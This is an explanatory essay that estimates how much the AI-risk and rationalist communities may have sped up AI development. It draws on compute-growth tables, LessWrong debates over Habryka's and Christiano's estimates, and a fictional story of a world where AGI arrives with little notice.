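| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | GPT-3's compute reached | GPT-4's compute reached | Delay compared with GPT-4's release in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Better chips only, with flat budgets | Early 2026 | Mid-2036 | 13 years |
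| 3.2 times | Notable models of all kinds, 2010 to mid-2020 | May 2022 | January 2026 | 2.8 years |
| 4 times | The largest models since 2018 | January 2022 | February 2025 | 1.9 years |
| 6.9 times | The largest models, 2010 to mid-2020 | August 2021 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| 9.5 times | Notable language models, 2017 to 2024 | June 2021 | April 2023 | 1 month |

The estimated delay also depends on which earlier model GPT-3 is compared with. Google's chatbot Meena had used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, a gap that fourfold annual growth would close in less than ten months. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and growth at the same rate would take 3.4 years to close that gap.

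At any of the growth rates that Epoch AI measured, the commenter's "handful of years" looks about right or even too long. Branwen's view requires a rate closer to the 1.5-fold one, at which companies keep their budgets flat and wait for chips to get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. The delay is therefore short if developers spent more because they were competing over products, but it could be more than a decade if a few people had to persuade them.

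The historical rates can't settle this, because labs that wanted AGI produced some of the growth they measure. Even the two rates based on data ending in mid-2020 include systems from OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone who thinks these labs caused most of the growth should choose a lower rate than any Epoch AI measured.

### Estimates from months to decades

People on the rationalist forums took up the question again in 2023. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which explains why Lightcone closed a workspace for people concerned about AI risk, he wrote that these circles had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought, with some uncertainty, that they had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

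Habryka suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better at making progress toward it than the average AI researcher. He thought a less likely explanation was that their communities attract people who are unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas, and who might do well at AI research anyway.

A reader asked whether the suggested speed-up to AI was something like 6 to 48 months or more than a decade. Habryka, who evidently wrote the reply, called a decade "quite extreme" as an average expectation and gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalist community had sped AI up by that much. Another participant, who was very angry about what had happened, put the speed-up at around five years.

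Someone who helped revive LessWrong in 2017 was surprised that the figure was so low, having thought that people believed it was 10 to 40 years. They gave no calculation for the higher range, and were mainly arguing that LessWrong's work on the dangers of AI had been worth more than five years of extra time. A reply defended the lower figure, arguing that unless hardware stopped improving, the methods of 2023 would have become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try them.

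Another commenter listed researchers who would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, including Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. This is a good objection to the longest estimates of the delay. But Sutskever made his case for compute at OpenAI, whose founders were partly motivated by fear of AI, and Hassabis met an early investor through Yudkowsky. Without these connections, the researchers might have had less money and different employers.

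It is also hard to say how much credit these circles deserve for each lab. Another participant in the discussion accepted that they were responsible for Anthropic but was less sure about OpenAI. Key people had talked at events that effective altruists organized, but that is only weak evidence that OpenAI wouldn't have existed otherwise.

Most of these figures are guesses by people who were close to the events and often felt guilty or defensive about them. The five-year estimate is the most useful because it rests on a reason others can check, that hardware limits how long everyone can overlook a method. It is higher than most of the delays in the table, but it covers the whole influence of these circles since before DeepMind was founded, while the table covers a single jump.

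### Conviction when it was rare

A few people can have a large effect on a field when nearly everyone else is working on something different. In another forum discussion, one participant used this to explain how a small safety community could have sped up AI. Its members did a small share of all AI research, but a much larger share of the research by people aiming at AGI.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 5,000 AI researchers are trying to build AGI, and that 20 of the 50 are worried about its dangers. Those 20 make up 0.4% of the field but 40% of the people working toward AGI. If the number working toward AGI later grows to 1,000, the same 20 make up only 2% of that group. One more worried person joining a lab would then change much less than before.

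The participant concluded that new safety researchers would speed up AI far less now that belief in AGI was common. Someone who had written a plan for reducing AI risk had come to a similar view. In mid-2022 this person worried a good deal that a careful AI lab would accelerate the field, but worried less after ChatGPT because so many companies were already racing.

A critic replied that many researchers who now talk about AGI do so only because it has become respectable. The critic argued that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still speed up its development more than others do, because they work out what to build next. The critic pointed out that Anthropic, whose staff took superintelligence more seriously than most, had started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind and caught up.

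Anthropic's success fits this argument, but the company also had experienced founders and a lot of money from Amazon and Google. Its history shows that conviction can help a lab even after others have adopted the same goal. The point about rarity still seems right for the early years, when most language researchers doubted that scale would be enough.

### Could a late start catch up?

Starting later need not delay AGI by the same amount. The reader who had asked Habryka about his estimate thought that even a ten-year head start would have brought AGI forward by less than four years. Demand from video games and other industries would still have funded better chips. Someone would eventually have trained a large model on them, impressed investors, and gone through the early stages much faster than the real labs did. On this view, the late starters would fall far behind only if progress depended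 on many ideas that people had to discover one after another.

Others had made a related argument for OpenAI's approach. If researchers solved all the hard problems with small models before trying large ones, the last step to superhuman AI would require only money. Scaling up early speeds up progress at first but leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

Some evidence suggests that a latecomer could have caught up quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for notable language models grew much faster than for AI models in general, and growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year in mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Epoch AI suggests, though it isn't confident in this explanation, that researchers before 2018 may have been using far less compute than was available. Growth would then have been easy up to about 10²² operations,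 after which a lab needed a large dedicated cluster of chips. If so, a latecomer could quickly use whatever chips already existed but would then have to build more.

Genewein and colleagues' estimates can be used to calculate roughly how far behind a late start would leave companies. Suppose work on large models starts five years late, but chips have improved on schedule and companies immediately spend as much as they would have been spending without the delay. They would still lack five years of algorithmic improvements, which at threefold a year are worth 3⁵, or 243 times the compute. Effective compute, which combines chips, spending and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so they would need about 2.4 years to make that up. A ten-year delay would leave them about 4.8 years behind.

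The figure could be lower, since researchers working on small models would have found some of the better algorithms anyway. But chips might have improved more slowly without demand from AI labs, and huge data centers take time to build. Kaplan's finding that algorithms have dominated recent progress makes quick catch-up somewhat less likely than it seemed during the 2023 forum discussion.

### A story about a quiet AGI

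An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a world in which nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are never founded. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs do most of the research. Transformers still appear, because they are useful for translation and easy to run on many chips at once, but nobody talks about making them bigger and bigger.

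In this story, the first large language models are somewhat better than GPT-2 and arrive as an ordinary cloud service. Companies use them for customer support and purchasing. Hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, but they run out of money, and the big companies quietly copy the idea. A "productivity spring" in 2025 shows everyone how useful the models are. By the start of 2027, companies are putting billions of dollars into models that run on much better chips, and AI catches up with its real-world level within a few years. By then businesses rely on AI for many decisions, and hardly anyone has thought about how to control it.

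None of this is evidence about what would have happened, as the essay acknowledges. The essay is meant to challenge the assumption that a world without people worried about AI risk would have had more time to make AI safe. It usefully shows that slower early progress can be followed by faster progress later.

Some details make the catch-up look easier than it would be. In the story, training a model as big as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars by about 2026, compared with a hundred million or more in reality. Chips that improve 1.5-fold a year would cut a $100 million bill only to about $20 million in four years. The story also includes a fictional decision by the Dutch company ASML to license its most advanced chip-making technology to several other firms during the pandemic. Without it, the late boom would run into a chip shortage.

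### Larger models, belief and money

Without the early believers, larger models, belief in AGI and heavy investment could each have come later by a different amount. The forum estimates often consider only how much somebody changed the date of AGI's arrival.

Larger models would probably have been delayed the least. Google and Microsoft were already building them for products, and the measured growth rates suggest that a model with GPT-3's compute would have arrived one to two years later than it did.

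Belief in AGI might have taken much longer to spread. The idea would have survived, since films about superintelligent machines go back at least to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968. But most researchers left their forecasts unchanged after GPT-3 and revised them only once they could use ChatGPT. Google had built a chatbot by January 2020 and was afraid to release it. Without OpenAI, a company could have built models that might change people's minds and kept them private for years.

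Gradual growth would also have made the evidence less striking. On GPT-3's scaling curve, doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3%. If companies had enlarged their models one doubling at a time, each new model would have looked like a small improvement on the last. After the same total growth, the models would have had the same abilities, but no single result would have made people like Branwen reconsider.

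The best discussion of investment is in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 essay by Paul Christiano. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers people prefer. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. Habryka argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft.

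Christiano replied that ChatGPT had a large effect because people had underestimated language models. He said the gap between their expectations and what the models could do "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought OpenAI could have produced a similar chatbot by training on examples of good conversations.

The two had started out far apart, but when they estimated how much sooner the $10 billion would bring AGI, both answers were under four months. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT at all, the delay would have been one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, so he estimated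 8 to 16 weeks.

In 2023, a critic of Anthropic argued that competition from the company had probably led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, and had brought AGI forward by three to five months. The effect might grow over time, because earlier products attract money and talent, which speed up the next products.

The person who wrote the plan for reducing AI risk answered that releasing a product a few months early is very different from bringing AGI forward by the same amount. Research would have continued in the meantime, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive whenever people saw it. If investors respond mainly to what the best model can do, an early chatbot makes little difference. If they need time to notice the technology, hire people and build data centers, every month of earlier excitement helps bring AGI forward. The plan's writer thought the truth lay somewhere in between.

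These estimates concern single products or companies at a time when AI was already popular. Early believers could have had a much larger effect on investment before then. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) finds that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 3.1. By the same formula as before, a lab that suddenly spends ten times as much is about 2.6 years ahead of that trend (range 2.0 to 3.3). Microsoft's worry about Google suggests that competition over products would eventually have pushed spending up, but it doesn't show that any company would have made the first large increase by itself.

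### Removing the people also removes the evidence

A claim about what would have happened without someone needs a baseline. In a forum debate about whether OpenAI was making the world more dangerous, a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute pointed out that the answer can depend heavily on whether an organization's staff are assumed to vanish, find jobs elsewhere, or stay and work toward a different goal. The person who started the debate settled on a world in which OpenAI didn't exist but its researchers did.

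Imagining a world without risk-concerned people raises the same problem, because several of them produced the results that were supposed to persuade everyone else.

| What is different | Evidence that people would probably have had by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Risk-concerned researchers publish the same results but never argue that AGI is near | The scaling laws and GPT-3, as in reality |
| The same people work on AI but don't worry about its dangers | Baidu's curves, the transformer, and perhaps the scaling laws and GPT-3 |
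| They never enter AI | Baidu's curves, the transformer and GPT-1, but probably not the Kaplan scaling laws or a model as large as GPT-3 |

If the only change had been that the researchers kept quiet about AGI, people outside OpenAI could have judged GPT-3 for themselves. That scenario is the fairest test of whether the evidence was enough, but also the least realistic. Amodei wanted a larger language model partly to test a safety method on it. Without that motive, he might have worked on something else, or he might have built the same model because he also thought language was a fast route to AGI.

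If these people had never entered AI, we would have to ask whether someone else would have produced the evidence, rather than how others would have interpreted it. Anthropic's future founders would not have worked on the scaling research or GPT-3, but Radford and Sutskever would still have been at OpenAI to build the first GPT models. They might well have continued to larger ones, but with fewer colleagues who wanted to use most of the lab's compute on a single run.

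Indirect effects make the comparison even harder. Fear of DeepMind helped motivate OpenAI's founders. If nobody had helped DeepMind find its first investors, OpenAI might never have existed, and the scaling laws might have come from Google several years later. But Google might also have hired Sutskever back and given Noam Shazeer the chips he wanted, and then the delay could have been very short.
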